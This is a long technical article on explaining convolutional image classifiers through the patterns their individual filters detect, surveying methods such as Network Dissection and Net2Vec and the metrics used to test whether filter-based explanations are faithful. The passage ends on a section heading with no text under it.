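# Explaining a CNN's decision by the patterns its filters detect, and testing whether the explanation is faithful

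## What a filter detects, and what makes an explanation faithful

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that sorts images into classes, such as "cat" or "car", by passing each image through a series of layers. Every layer holds many filters, small sets of learned numbers that respond wherever a certain visual pattern occurs. The network learns its filters from labelled images, and no engineer specifies what each one should respond to, so anyone who wants to know why it labelled a photograph "cat" has to work it out afterwards. One natural way is to name the patterns the filters respond to and say which of them the decision depended on, but such an explanation can sound right without matching how the network made the decision.

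High accuracy does not rule this out. In *Examining CNN Representations With Respect To Dataset Bias*, Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2017) trained the CNN AlexNet on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, each with 40 labels such as "smiling" or "black hair". The network's error rate was 8.1% on the label "wearing lipstick", compared with an average of 11.1% across all labels. Yet when the researchers covered the mouth or pasted in a different one on two faces, the lipstick score barely changed. Their heatmaps traced the score to patterns unrelated to lipstick, which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) later identified as features of the eyes in *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*.

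Two altered faces are only a demonstration, but it is easy to see how such a network could come about. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) tabulates a set of face images with labels of the same kind, in which women account for 99% of the images labelled "wearing lipstick" and all of those labelled "heavy makeup". A network can score well on lipstick by using any cue that tends to accompany it, and this shortcut also works on test images from the same collection. It can fail on images where lipstick and the cue don't occur together. In their 2017 study, Zhang and colleagues looked inside the network for pairs of attributes that it had wrongly associated, then selected test images that didn't fit the association. On the five worst such combinations, accuracy was 40.2%, against 73.8% on ordinary images with the same attributes. They concede that not every shortcut is clearly a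 mistake. Rosy cheeks, for example, are indirectly connected with lipstick, and people may disagree about whether a network should use them.

### From pixels to a class score

A filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays the grid over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products together with a constant, and writes the sum into a new grid at the matching position. It then slides the filter along and repeats the step until it has covered the image. The new grid is the filter's feature map. Most CNNs next apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero, so that the activation at row i and column j is

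x_ij = max(0, w · p_ij + b),

where w stands for the weights, p_ij for the patch at that position and b for the constant. A filter "fires" where this number is well above zero.

Filters in the first layer take pixel colours as input. Filters in later layers take the whole stack of feature maps from the layer below, so they can respond to arrangements of simpler patterns. The receptive field of an activation is the region of the image that can influence it. It is 3×3 pixels for a 3×3 filter in the first layer and 5×5 for a 3×3 filter in the layer directly above. After a dozen layers it may cover most of an animal. Zhang and colleagues describe filters in low layers as responding mostly to textures and filters in high layers as more likely to respond to parts of objects. But an ordinary high-layer filter can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated patterns. Their example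 is a filter that responds to both the head and the leg of a cat.

The final layers turn the top feature maps into one raw score per class, the logit, and softmax converts the logits into probabilities. In the simplest design, the network averages each feature map k into a single number a_k and computes the logit of class c as a weighted sum, z_c = Σ_k w_ck a_k + b_c. Filter k therefore contributes w_ck a_k to the logit of a class such as "cat". AlexNet has three further layers at this point, so its logits are not a direct weighted sum of this kind, but its ReLUs allow a similar calculation for any one image. Each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. If we hold fixed which ReLUs do which, the score Y is a weighted sum of the activations in a chosen layer, Y = ν · x + β, where x lists those activations and ν is the gradient of Y, the rate at which the score changes with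 each activation.

The lipstick study used this formula and then searched for a small set of activations that nearly reproduced the score by themselves. The weights ν hold for only one image, because a different image turns different ReLUs on and off. Switching off a filter is a large change that can also turn ReLUs in later layers on or off, so the resulting fall in the score may not equal the filter's weight times its activation.

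### Four claims in one sentence

"This image is a cat because of the head" sounds like a single statement. Said of a CNN and its filters, it contains four.

| Claim | What it is about | How it can be false |
|---|---|---|
| The filter detects heads | The filter's behaviour over many images | It fires on legs as well |
| It fired on this head | One feature map for one image | Its peak lies on the cushion behind the cat |
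| Its firing raised the cat score | The layers above the filter | They give its output no weight, or a negative one |
| Little else did | The rest of the network | Filters for fur raised the score just as much |

Any of these four claims can be true while the next is false. A face network could contain a filter that responds only to painted lips, and that filter could fire on the mouth in a photograph, while the lipstick score came almost entirely from the eyes. A filter that responds to a single part is good evidence that the network detects the part, but it doesn't show how the network uses the detection. Zhang and colleagues, who train filters to represent single object parts, claim more than this when they write that such filters let people identify "without ambiguity" which parts a network uses for classification. Each study of filter-based explanations tests one or more of the four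 claims. Labelling a filter by the images that activate it gives evidence about what it detects, and calculating its share of a logit gives evidence about whether it raised the score. Covering part of the photograph tests whether that part mattered, but not which filter carried the information.

The claims about the score can concern necessity or sufficiency. A pattern is necessary if removing it changes the decision, and sufficient if it produces the decision on its own. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, define both for sets of pixels. A sufficient set is a smallest set that keeps the original class when everything else is masked. A necessary set is a smallest set that changes the class when only that set is masked. A complete set keeps the class when everything else is masked and changes it when only the set is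 masked. Sufficient sets found with their search method averaged about 4% of the image across three image classifiers and three collections of photographs.

That figure can mislead, because a set can preserve the label while losing nearly all the confidence. The network labelled one photograph of a washbasin with a confidence of 0.6, but its confidence in that label was only 0.04 with the sufficient set alone. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) uses a stricter definition, in which a region is sufficient only if the network keeps at least 90% of its original confidence when the rest of the image is blank or heavily blurred.

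*Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) reports that an image often has several minimal sufficient sets, even under the stricter standard. If a cat's head is one and its striped flank is another, the label may well stay the same when the head is covered, because the flank is still visible. A researcher who tested only for necessity would then conclude that the head did not matter, and one who tested only for sufficiency would conclude that it explained the decision. Both would overlook the flank, which makes the claim that little else mattered false.

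### Plausible and faithful

The vocabulary for this problem comes largely from research on language. The opinion paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model actually reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. For example, a text generator that has learned from human-written justifications will produce plausible reasons for any decision, whether or not those reasons played a part in it. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst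 outcome in such a case.

When a network works as people expect, a faithful explanation also looks plausible, so the difference between the two qualities is easy to miss. Wang and Wang (2022) point out in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* that when a network doesn't work as people expect, a faithful explanation looks implausible and gets a low score on any metric that rewards agreement with human expectations. A faithful heatmap for the lipstick network would highlight the eyes, and a person grading heatmaps would call it wrong.

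In an extreme instance, Wang and Wang took the CNN VGG-16 with random, untrained weights, which classified 0.1% of a standard set of photographs correctly. They then altered the photographs, too slightly for people to notice, until the same untrained network classified 99.96% correctly. Heatmaps for this network do not concentrate on the objects, which makes them look like poor explanations. But a heatmap that neatly outlined the objects would be misleading, because the network never learned to recognise them.

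Training a network to produce plausible explanations also does not by itself make them faithful. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) compared several ways of using explanations to guide training, in a controlled setting with a planted shortcut. Some improved the explanations' plausibility more consistently than their fidelity (faithfulness). Another could make the network more robust to a change in the shortcut and make it focus more on the foreground while fidelity fell.

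### Three assumptions and the tests they license

Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed how researchers had been testing faithfulness and found no agreed definition. They identified three assumptions behind the tests but did not endorse them. Each assumption is the basis for a kind of test, and each kind would give the wrong result in some cases.

The model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If this is true, an explanation method fails when it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. The assumption also implies that when an explanation can itself generate predictions, as a short list of rules can, those predictions should match the model's. When it cannot, experimenters can ask people to guess the model's output from the input and the explanation.

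Wang and Wang supply a hard case for the first of these tests. Their models classify handwritten digits, and each computes a class score by multiplying every pixel by a weight and adding the products. A list of the products is therefore an exact account of the calculation. They took one such model and changed the weights on the top left corner pixel so that this pixel had the largest product for every class. All the class scores rose by the same amount, so every decision stayed the same, and accuracy was 79.51% before and after. Yet the largest product had always fallen inside a box drawn around the digit, and now it never did. A method that reported both calculations correctly would fail the test. One can object that the corner pixel made no difference to which digit won, and that a good explanation ought to leave it out. That is a fair reply if the explanation is meant to account for the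 choice between digits. It is no reply if the explanation is meant to account for the score, and many heatmap methods explain the score. (Real CNNs that decide alike but receive different explanations raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.)

The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. To test an explanation method under this assumption, researchers change an input slightly, check that the output stays the same, and count it against the method if the explanation changes. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this test better for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because one counterexample is enough to fail a method, but passing any practical number of tests doesn't prove the method faithful.

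In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether a model that keeps the same verdict also keeps using the same information. They trained a text classifier in two stages. The first stage picks out 20% of the words in a sentence from a film review, and the second judges the sentence positive or negative from those words alone, so the chosen words show directly what information the verdict used. The researchers then replaced some words with near-synonyms, kept only the versions that left the verdict unchanged, and searched for the version whose chosen words differed most. With 10% of the words replaced, 31.8% of the sentences had a version in which the classifier relied on entirely different words, and with 20% replaced, 50.5% did. Ju and colleagues note that with only two possible verdicts, even random reasoning would agree with itself half the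 time. Because the researchers searched for the largest differences, these figures do not describe typical rewordings. They do show that a model's workings can change while its verdict stays the same, in which case a faithful explanation should change too.

Heatmaps rely on the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. If so, erasing the parts a heatmap ranks highest should change the decision, and erasing the lowest-ranked parts should not. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this assumption has drawn justified criticism. It fails, for example, when a cat score equals the larger of two activations, one for the head and one for the tail, and both are 5. Erasing either part leaves the score at 5, but erasing both reduces it to 0, so testing the parts one at a time would miss that together they account for the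 whole score.

Real classifiers behave similarly. In Kelly and Chockler's washbasin photograph, the complete set of pixels alone gave a confidence of 0.757. Adding another group of pixels, which the network also classified as a washbasin on its own, lowered the confidence to 0.6. This is hard to reconcile with every pixel making a fixed contribution. In another photograph, a small set of pixels was enough for the label "ladybug", but adding a few more from the same image (the paper gives both 10 and 20) changed the label to "eft", a young newt. The full photograph was again classified as a ladybug.

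Another weakness of erasure is that the choice of what replaces the erased input can decide which method wins. Ju and colleagues showed this by comparing three methods of scoring words. When they deleted words outright, the method that scores words by deleting them came first. When they substituted likely alternatives, the method that scores words by substitution came first. A padding scheme designed to suit the third method put that one first. They conclude that an erasure test is itself a method of scoring importance, so it measures how closely two methods agree rather than whether either is faithful.

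### Who may judge, and by how much

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, because they cannot see the network's reasoning. Anyone who could judge this would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. People can report whether an explanation convinces them, but that measures its plausibility. The same objection applies to reference answers supplied by people, such as an outline of the region that a network ought to have used. An explanation method must also work when the model is wrong, and in that case the model may have ignored the right region.

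They extend the warning to experiments that test whether explanations help people do a job better, and illustrate it with a hypothetical system that shows a heatmap over the words of a text. The heatmap highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn that the nicer-looking heatmaps go with the better answers, so they trust the model at the right moments and do well at their task. The heatmaps help them without showing which words the model used. The example is deliberately extreme, but they point out that any correlation between how good an explanation looks and how often the model is right will help users to some degree. User studies can therefore show that explanations are useful, which is enough for some purposes, but not that they are faithful.

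Cynthia Rudin argued for building models that are understandable by construction instead of explaining opaque ones after the fact. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that inherent interpretability is a claim that must pass the same tests as any other. They cite attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns weights to words. Researchers had treated these weights as explanations until later experiments cast doubt on that interpretation.

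In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) examined text classifiers in which one component selects words and another decides from those words alone. The decision had no other input, so the field had accepted the selected words as faithful explanations. But the first component could in principle determine the answer itself and encode it in the selection, for instance in the positions of the words. To test for such a signal, they trained a separate classifier to predict the model's decision from the positions alone. On a four-way news task, where chance is 25%, it was right between 35% and 42% of the time, depending on the model. As they note, this does not prove that the models used the signal, but nothing in the design prevents it. The same doubt applies to a CNN filter with a simple label. Its feature map may peak on heads,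 while later layers use other information in the map, such as the animal's size.

Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers should ask how faithful an explanation method is, for which models and tasks, and on which sorts of input, rather than conclude that faithful explanation is impossible even if every method fails some test. An explanation that people can read is much simpler than the network it describes, so it loses information and must differ from the network on some inputs. A search for counterexamples will therefore always succeed, and researchers will learn little from it. A method could be faithful enough for judging film reviews but not for answering questions, or trustworthy for one group of similar images but not beyond it. Jacovi and Goldberg left it to others to build a graded measure of faithfulness.

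### Putting a number on faithfulness

In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) treat an explanation as a property of the input, such as "contains a zebra" for a photograph that a classifier labelled "savannah", and measure its faithfulness in two ways.

The consistency of an explanation for an input x is the probability that another input, drawn at random from all those given the same explanation, gets the same label as x. Averaged over inputs, this equals the success rate of someone who sees only the explanation and guesses labels in proportion to how often they accompany it. Sufficiency here is stricter, because the other input is drawn from all those for which the explanation is true, even if the system explains them differently. If the system once justified "savannah" by "contains a zebra", then every photograph with a zebra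 in it should get "savannah", including those that the system explains by a baobab tree. (Sufficiency of a set of pixels, by contrast, concerns a single image with the rest of it masked.) Suppose that the explanation is "the head filter fired" and that the filter fires on 1,000 images, of which the network labels 930 "cat". For any of those 930, the explanation has a sufficiency of 0.93.

No experiment is needed to show that SHAP, a widely used method that divides a score among the features of an input, has perfect consistency. Its shares always add up to the score minus a fixed constant, so the label can be recovered from them. LIME, which fits a simple model near the input, does not have perfect consistency. Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that nobody can verify an explanation system from the outside unless it reuses explanations, because if every image has its own explanation, there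 is nothing to compare.

Consistency and sufficiency both depend on the sample of images. In the paper's example, an explanation of an animal recogniser can safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. Similarly, if painted lips and made-up eyes nearly always occur together in a collection, "the lips are painted" will predict the lipstick network's label very well and score high on both measures, even though the network relies on the eyes. Only images that separate the two, such as faces with pasted mouths, would lower the score. Both measures compare explanations only with the network's outputs, so they can't distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same outputs on every sampled image.

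Later proposals try to define which comparisons should count. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), on language models that explain their own answers, judges an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict the model's output on a related but altered question. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) requires that importance scores predict, within a stated tolerance, the effect of interventions on the input, and that those interventions be of a kind the model encountered in training. The second requirement matters for image tests because a network that has never seen a photograph with a grey square over the middle may respond to the square as much as to the loss of what it covers.

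There is still no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, in which different proxies rest on different assumptions. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) rewrote eight existing measures in a common form and proved that three of them can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One of the three, comprehensiveness, is how much the score falls when one removes the highlighted part, and a large fall counts in the explanation's favour. Another is sufficiency, in yet another sense of the word, which is how much the score falls when one keeps only the highlighted part, and a small fall is better.

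Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favour different explanations. In an invented example, a cat photograph has a score of 0.9. Keeping only the head lowers the score by 0.3, to 0.6, and keeping only the tail lowers it by 0.6, to 0.3, so "because of the head" is the better explanation by sufficiency. Covering the head lowers the score by 0.1, to 0.8, and covering the tail lowers it by 0.3, to 0.6, so "because of the tail" is the better explanation by comprehensiveness.

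Shanklin and colleagues do not think either measure is mistaken, but they consider the demand for faithfulness incomplete until someone states what the explanation is supposed to mean. A highlighted region alone does not show whether the decision depended on that region or whether the region was enough to produce it. Comprehensiveness is the right measure if "because of the head" means that the label would have changed without the head, and sufficiency is the right measure if it means that the head alone would have produced the label.

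## Naming what filters respond to in ordinary networks

Without changing the network, researchers can check the claim that a filter detects heads. They run the network on many labelled images, record where the filter fires, and compare those places with where someone has marked a head.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) turned this comparison into a routine that works on any CNN. It first merged five existing image collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts: objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

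The routine then takes one filter at a time. It collects the filter's feature maps for every image and finds the threshold that only the top 0.5% of activations exceed. It enlarges each map to the size of the image and keeps the region above the threshold. For every concept, it compares this region with the pixels that have the concept's label, adding up over all images that have labels of the same category:

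IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them).

Intersection over union (IoU) is 0 when the regions never overlap and 1 when they coincide. A filter counts as a detector of a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the filter is labeled with the one that has the highest IoU.

Suppose a filter's region covers 50,000 pixels across the collection, 200,000 pixels are labelled "head", and 20,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 50,000 + 200,000 − 20,000 = 230,000 pixels, so the IoU is 20,000 / 230,000, or about 0.087. The filter passes as a head detector even though 60% of its region lies outside heads. With only 10,000 shared pixels it would still pass, at 0.042, with 80% of its region outside heads. A good match can also score low because the region has a fixed size. Even a filter that fired only on heads could reach at most 50,000 / 200,000, or 0.25.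 Bau and colleagues found that moving the cut-off changes how many filters count as detectors but not the ranking of networks. The counts are therefore better for comparing networks than for establishing how many filters actually detect something.

A filter with a modest score can still be useful. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied a later version of the routine to a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. This version uses the top 1% of activations, and a second network marks the concepts instead of people. One filter matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09. The researchers then tested this filter on ImageNet, a separate set of photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. A simple threshold on the filter's highest activation distinguished airliners and warplanes from everything else with a balanced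 accuracy of 85.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. The network had been trained only on scene labels, such as "runway" and "hangar", without the label "airplane".

The 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of that network matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several filters sometimes matched the same concept. Filters two layers earlier matched 25 parts, the most of any layer.

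### How many filters get a name people accept

The 2017 study used human raters to check the automatic labels for AlexNet, trained on photographs of 205 types of scene. Raters had already described many of the network's filters in their own words, and other raters had confirmed some of those descriptions. For each filter with a confirmed description, raters looked at 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and said whether the automatic label described most of them. The last column below is the product of the two before it.

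| Convolutional layer | Filters with a confirmed human description | Automatic labels accepted, among those filters | Accepted automatic labels as a share of all filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 37% | 22% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 56% | 28% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 54% | 35% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 59% | 40% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 71% | 54% |

In the fifth layer, raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions, so the automatic labels were somewhat worse than the human ones. The gap was much wider in the first layer, where raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human descriptions, because Broden has too few words for the simple colours and textures those filters detect. A filter whose pattern is missing from the vocabulary gets a poor label or none, however consistently it behaves. Even when the vocabulary has a suitable word, people and the routine may choose differently.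 For example, raters described one filter as responding to windows, and the routine labelled it "chequered".

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) breaks these filters down by type. Of the 194 in the fifth layer, 114 responded to whole objects and only 16 to parts. An explanation such as "because of the head" needs filters for parts, and this network had few. However, what a network learns depends a good deal on its task. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input.

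### Why single filters at all

Earlier work had reported that random mixtures of filters look just as meaningful as the filters themselves. If so, a label such as "airplane" would not set a filter apart from a random mixture. Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 filters of AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random mixtures, each a weighted sum of all the original feature maps. They chose weights that form a rotation, which later layers can reverse exactly. If f(x) is the layer's original output for image x and Q is the matrix of weights, the rotated output is r = Qf(x). If g is the rest of the network, then g(Qᵀr) = g(f(x)) because Qᵀ undoes Q, so the network can still make exactly the same decisions.

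The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original filters. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network can learn from rotated filters. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet that had 50.3% accuracy and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original filters and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

This is good evidence that labelling single filters isn't arbitrary, because training tends to line filters up with patterns that people can name. It is also evidence that the alignment isn't necessary for the network's decisions, since two networks can make identical decisions while one has five times as many nameable detectors as the other. A similar rotation may happen by accident during training. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations as the network learns, left accuracy about the same (50.5%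 against 50.0%) but markedly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it makes it easier for filters to rotate.

### Looking for parts

Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, tested specifically for parts and used a stricter test. They took a version of AlexNet trained to locate objects, and photographs with outlines of 105 parts from 16 kinds of object, such as a cat's ear or a car's wheel. They counted every peak in a filter's feature map as a detection of the part. A peak in the last convolutional layer has a receptive field that covers most of the object, so for each filter and part they trained a small correction that turned the peak into a box of roughly the right size and position. A box was correct if its IoU with the marked part was at least 0.4. Each filter then received an average precision,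 a score out of 100 that rises as the filter finds more of the marked parts and falls with false alarms.

The researchers gave the network every advantage they could. They searched only inside the outline of the right object, used photographs from the network's own training set, and let a search procedure pick the best group of filters for each part. Even so, only 34 of the 105 parts scored above 30. Fewer than that have a good filter of their own, since the count allows groups:

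- For people's heads, one filter scored 58.2, and adding others did not help.
- For horses' legs, the best single filter scored 23.4, and a group of 14 brought the score to 33.0.
- For cows' heads, the best single filter scored 24.6, and a group of 34 reached 41.7.
- For people's feet, even the best group scored only 2.6.

Filters generally detected large parts better than small ones. For 71 parts, a group of filters found more than half of the marked examples, if false alarms are ignored. Many parts therefore have filters that usually fire when the part is present, but these filters also fire in many other places.

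Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also asked how many filters respond to any part. For each filter and kind of object, two annotators looked at the ten photographs of that object that activated the filter most, and named a pattern if at least seven showed the same one. For an average kind of object, 7% of the 256 filters responded to a part, 3% to background such as grass, and 10% to something else, often a colour or several neighbouring parts. The annotators could not identify a pattern for most of the rest.

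These figures look far worse than the 194 of 256 filters with confirmed descriptions in Network Dissection, but the two tests differ. Here the annotators judged each filter on one kind of object at a time, so a filter for wheels counted as a part filter for cars but not for cats. The networks had also learned different tasks. Still, most filters in an ordinary network do not represent parts of the object in the image.

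### Patterns spread over several filters

The groups of filters raise the possibility that a network represents a pattern jointly, with no single filter responsible for it. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested this on the Broden images with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. For each concept they learned one weight per filter and combined the thresholded feature maps:

M = σ(Σ_k w_k · [A_k > T_k]).

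Here A_k is the activation of filter k at a given position, T_k is its top-0.5% threshold, and the bracket is 1 if the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and the position counts as part of the concept if that value is above one half. Using a single filter is the special case in which all other weights are zero.

In the last convolutional layer, the weighted combination of filters outlined 75.7% of the 682 concepts at least as well as the best single filter, when tested on images not used for fitting. In the first layer, it did so for 91.6%. Most of the exceptions were very small objects or concepts with few training images, for which the fitted weights were unreliable. Outlining performance peaked at 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Judging whether a concept appeared anywhere in the image took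 about 50 filters for most categories.

This is consistent with the rotation experiment, in which mixtures did worse than single filters, because those mixtures were random, while Fong and Vedaldi fitted theirs to each concept. Both results make sense if the best filter for a concept holds much of the information about it and other filters hold the rest. Fong and Vedaldi's weights support this reading. From the third layer on, for about 80% of concepts, filters that matched the concept well on their own also tended to get large weights in the combination.

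There is a limit to what fitted weights can show. They reveal that information about dogs is available in a layer, but the network's later layers have weights of their own and may combine the same filters differently. (Some explanation methods use a concept direction, a fitted combination of this kind, as their unit in place of the filter.)

### One filter, several patterns

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how often the same filter was the best match for more than one concept. Some sharing is unavoidable, because 682 concepts across 256 filters is an average of 2.7 per filter. A shared filter can still be easy to understand. One was the best match for sheep, horses and cows, and it seemed to respond to the torsos of farm animals, so a single broader name covers all three.

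A polysemantic filter responds to seemingly unrelated things, so no single familiar name fits it. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found one that responded to wheels in photographs of cars, legs in photographs of cows and paws in photographs of cats. They thought it might respond to several different things, or to one more abstract pattern that people don't recognise. All three parts touch the ground, which may be a clue to such a pattern, but nobody tested this. The labels "wheel", "leg" and "paw" are each accurate for some photographs and wrong for others, so when an explanation calls this the wheel filter, the filter may have responded to a cat's paw.

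Guo, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization*, gave each filter of a bird classifier a range of attributes with probabilities, so that one filter might be likely to mean "blue head" and also "black head". If a second filter that responds only to blue heads also activates, the head is probably blue; otherwise it is probably black. The weakness is that when an image activates a filter, the method credits every attribute in the image's description equally, including those of the wings and feet, and relies on other images to cancel the wrong ones. This should work less well for attributes that nearly always occur together, as many do in birds.

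### What the strongest activations leave out

Most labels come from the images or regions that activate a filter most. Network Dissection draws a filter's region from only the top 0.5% of its activations, but the network passes every activation above zero to the next layer. A filter that responds most strongly to heads may also respond moderately to many other things.

There is direct evidence that the top images are unrepresentative. When annotators for Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues looked at ten images per filter, 59 of the 105 marked parts appeared to have a matching filter. The count fell to 34 when the test covered all the photographs and included false alarms. The researchers suggest that this may be why earlier work, which looked at a few strong responses, reported that filters correspond to parts. Zhou and colleagues saw the same effect in their rotated network. The top images for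 one random mixture looked like a consistent set of heads, but its IoU over the whole collection was lower than that of an ordinary head filter.

A filter can also miss the concept it is labelled with. Fong and Vedaldi took the best single filter for "dog" and found many images of dogs in which its region did not overlap the dog at all, often because no activation reached the threshold. These failures were not visible in the filter's top images. Fong and Vedaldi recommend showing examples from across the range of a filter's performance, from the lowest tenth to the highest. For dogs and airplanes, the best single filter produced recognisable outlines only towards the top of that range, while the fitted combination of filters produced them nearly throughout.

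### Synthetic images and human predictions

Feature visualisation is another way to find out what a filter responds to. A program creates an image that activates the filter, rather than searching a collection for one. It usually starts from noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to increase the activation. The resulting images can be filled with repeated eyes, fur or wheels, which can make the filter's meaning seem obvious.

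*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) tested how well synthetic images and ordinary photographs help people predict a feature map's responses. Participants saw images that strongly activate a feature map, then predicted how it would respond to other images. With synthetic images they were right 82% of the time (±4 points), compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs they were significantly more accurate, as well as faster and more confident. Photographs had the advantage in most layers, for both experts and lay people, and for both hand-picked and randomly picked feature maps. When participants saw only one synthetic image, accuracy fell to 65%, which was also lower than with a single photograph.

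The synthetic images are informative, but searching a photograph collection is simpler and works better. Photographs may work better because an optimised image is unlike anything in the network's training data and can activate a filter strongly without resembling the photographs that normally activate it. Like every method based on extreme examples, the experiment is also limited because telling strong responses from weak ones is easier than predicting the responses in between.

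### Testing the labels and the scores

Newer automatic labelling methods use a language model, or a model that handles both images and text, to write descriptions instead of choosing them from a fixed vocabulary. *LINE* (2026) has a language model revise its label for each unit over several rounds, and needs no extra training. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tests whether labels improve when the model also sees contrasting examples, on filters from two CNNs and on images of skin lesions. Having so many ways to write labels makes the choice of how to score them more important.

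In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 scores for neuron explanations, drawn from past work and standard statistics. Their example uses six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A filter fires only on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet". In their terms, recall is the share of firing images that fit the label, and precision is the share of fitting images on which the filter fires.

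| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a filter that responds to pets, "animal" scores as well as "pet" on recall, and "dog" scores as well as "pet" on precision. Of the three measures, only IoU favors "pet". Showing people the top images and asking whether a label fits them amounts to measuring recall, because nobody checks the images to which the filter does not respond. Network Dissection's human test worked in nearly this way, so the raters' acceptance of its labels is weak evidence that the labels are not too broad, although Network Dissection chose them by IoU.

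Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests for scores. One removes half of a correct label's matches at random, as if the label were too narrow, and the other adds random matches until there are twice as many, as if it were too broad. A sound score should fall both times. They ran the tests on units from vision and language models and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. To pass, a score had to fall in more than 90% of cases. Only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve) passed all the tests. Recall never fell when they added matches. Correlation failed when they computed it on a sample made up half of top-activating inputs and half of random ones, a common way to save labour.

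Rare concepts cause most of the failures. If a filter fires on one image in a thousand, a score that gives equal credit for every image that doesn't activate it will be high for almost any rare label. AUC, the chance that a random image with the concept activates the filter more than a random image without it, has this problem. Oikarinen and colleagues note that a 2023 crowdsourced experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues used a closely related score.

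Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, so a harder test used units whose correct label was already known, such as the outputs for each class. Correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones, scoring 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for both IoU and F1 and 0.67 for recall. IoU turns activations into a yes or no before comparing them, which discards information that correlation keeps.

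Polysemantic filters also fit this scheme. If a filter fires on wheels or legs, the label "wheel" is too narrow, and a score that favours narrow labels will not reveal the error. A method that must give every filter one short phrase can hardly avoid this mistake. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) offers some support for richer labels. It had people judge five leading methods on more than just the top-activating images, using a design that cut the estimated cost from $108,000 to $720. Linear Explanations, which describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, clearly performed best.

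### From a label to a reason

Some systems already use automatic filter labels in explanations for users. *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek, 2024) describes a system that picks the ten filters that most influenced a decision, labels them automatically from their top images, and has a language model turn the list into prose. For one photograph of a lake, the explanation was that the network chose "lakeside" because it had detected water, walkways, and "volcanoes and mountains", among other things. If the mountain filter also responds to rooftops, the same explanation would be wrong for some photographs but sound just as plausible. Wojciechowski and colleagues warn that the labels are occasionally incorrect and that this limits how faithful the explanations can be.

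Their system has to calculate separately which filters are influential, because the kind of label that Oikarinen and colleagues study describes only how a filter's activation depends on the input image. The airplane filter would keep its label and its IoU even if later layers gave its output no weight.

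## Training each filter to detect one object part

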